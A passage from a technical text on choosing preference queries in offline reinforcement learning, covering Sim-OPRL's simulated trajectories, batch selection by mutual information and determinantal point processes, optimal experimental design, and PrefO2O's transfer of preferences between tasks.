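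Yang and colleagues report higher scores for OPRIDE than for LiRE on nine of ten tasks, with averages of 67 and 61. The comparison uses OPRIDE's scores from ten questions, which are enough to rank only about five segments, so LiRE's advantage can have little effect.

### Comparing simulated trajectories

If no recording shows the behaviour that would settle the question, a learner can generate one. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit a model of the environment to the recordings and show the judge trajectories simulated in it. Each round of their method, Sim-OPRL, has three steps:

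1. For every reward model in an ensemble, compute the best policy in the learned environment, with a penalty for entering states where the environment model is uncertain.
2. Simulate trajectories from these policies.
3. Ask about the two trajectories, from different policies, whose comparison the reward models predict least consistently.

The method is optimistic about rewards, because it considers every policy that might be best, and pessimistic about the environment. After the last question, it computes a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both the rewards and the environment.

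Pace and colleagues prove that the shortfall has two parts, one from errors in the environment model, ε_T, and one from errors in the reward. When the comparisons use recorded trajectories, the second part is proportional to the reward coverage coefficient C_r. Using simulated trajectories removes that factor, because they come from the policies that need to be compared. The number of labels required for a total shortfall of ε grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)². If ε is 20, a better environment model that lowers ε_T from 15 to 10 cuts the number of labels to a quarter.

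The table shows the number of labels needed to score within 20 points of the best policy on a scale of 0 to 100. The method in the last column can act in the real environment.

| Task | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Simulated pairs | Real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Half-cheetah, random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treating simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

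For the half-cheetah, Sim-OPRL needs 21 fewer labels but has to train an environment model and then recompute several policies as the rewards change. A person could probably judge 21 more clips in less time. For the sepsis task, it needs about 400 fewer judgements, which would be valuable if each one took a doctor several minutes. Pace and colleagues note that doctors could also judge synthetic patients without access to real records. But the judge must be able to make sense of the simulated trajectories, and a poor model may produce impossible ones, such as a can passing through the wall of the bin.

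### Choosing several questions at once

Choosing questions in batches reduces retraining and waiting, and also lets several judges work in parallel. Biyik and colleagues measure a batch by mutual information, which is how much the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward weights. The best batch is hard to find because the questions overlap. Two nearly identical pairs may each be informative, but once the judge has answered one, the other adds little. Choosing the best 10 out of 200 candidates by exhaustive search means evaluating about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches, which would take around 700 years at a million per second. Each evaluation also averages over 1,024 possible patterns of answers.

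The simplest shortcut takes the ten questions with the highest individual scores, which may be near-duplicates. Biyik and colleagues describe several ways to add variety:

- Medoid selection groups similar questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. A variant first discards every question that isn't on the outer boundary of the set.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one and repeats until ten remain.
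- A determinantal point process gives each batch a probability that rises with both the scores and the differences between questions.

The last method can assign two questions a probability proportional to q₁²q₂²(1 − s²), where q₁ and q₂ are their scores and s is their similarity. If both questions score 1 and their similarity is 0.9, this expression equals 0.19. Replacing one with a question that scores 0.7 and reduces the similarity to 0.1 raises the value to 0.49. Finding the most probable batch is still NP-hard, so the program repeatedly adds the question that raises the probability most. Biyik and colleagues report that this method learned best in their tests.

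Optimal experimental design uses a similar approach for linear rewards. A common version keeps the matrix V = λI + Σ x_i x_iᵀ and adds the pair that most increases its determinant, which shrinks the volume of the confidence set around the weights. Suppose λ = 1, there are two features, and the trajectories in each of nine earlier pairs differed by one unit in the first feature only. V then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Adding a tenth such pair raises the determinant by 10%, while adding a pair that differs by one unit in only the second feature doubles it.

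This rule doesn't use the verdicts, so it can also choose a subset of pairs that are already labelled without the bias that comes from filtering out surprising answers. Scoring a candidate takes about d² operations, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 candidates, each choice takes 100 million operations for 100 features and about 170 billion for 4,096. If the features come from a language model, computing them still takes far more operations than choosing the pairs.

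Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use experimental design when the learner can still act in the environment. Searching over all policies for the most informative comparison is intractable even with finitely many states and actions, so they draw reward weights at random from a distribution around the current estimate and run ordinary reinforcement learning on them. In the batch setting, the trajectories form a finite list, so a program can score the available pairs directly.

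### Preferences from earlier tasks

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses comparisons from other tasks and needs none for the new task. In a typical test, the program had 100 human comparisons for each of three source tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window. It learned to represent each segment as a short vector and each comparison as the difference between two of these vectors. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, then arranged these differences so that comparisons from different tasks overlapped.

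The program uses optimal transport to match the new task's unlabelled pairs to the old comparisons, looking for the assignment that best preserves the distances within each set. If 70% of a new pair's matches favoured the first segment, the program labels that segment as preferred, with a confidence of 0.7. It lowers the confidence if the autoencoder reconstructs the pair badly, which suggests that the pair is unlike anything in the old tasks. The program then uses the labels to train a reward model that starts from the old preferences.

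Wang and colleagues report that the policies matched or beat ones trained with labels for the target task. Performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the source and target tasks used different robots. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier transfer method, succeeded in 2 and 1 attempts, respectively.

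PrefO2O assumes that judges want similar things in related tasks, such as a direct approach and smooth movement. If the old judges favoured gentle handling and the new task is to throw cans into a distant bin, the transferred labels may penalise the right behaviour, and there would be no new verdicts to reveal the mistake. PrefO2O's policy also learns by acting in the new environment, so the method doesn't solve the strict batch problem. PEARL's original version was designed for offline data, but it matches raw states and actions and requires both tasks to have the same number of each.
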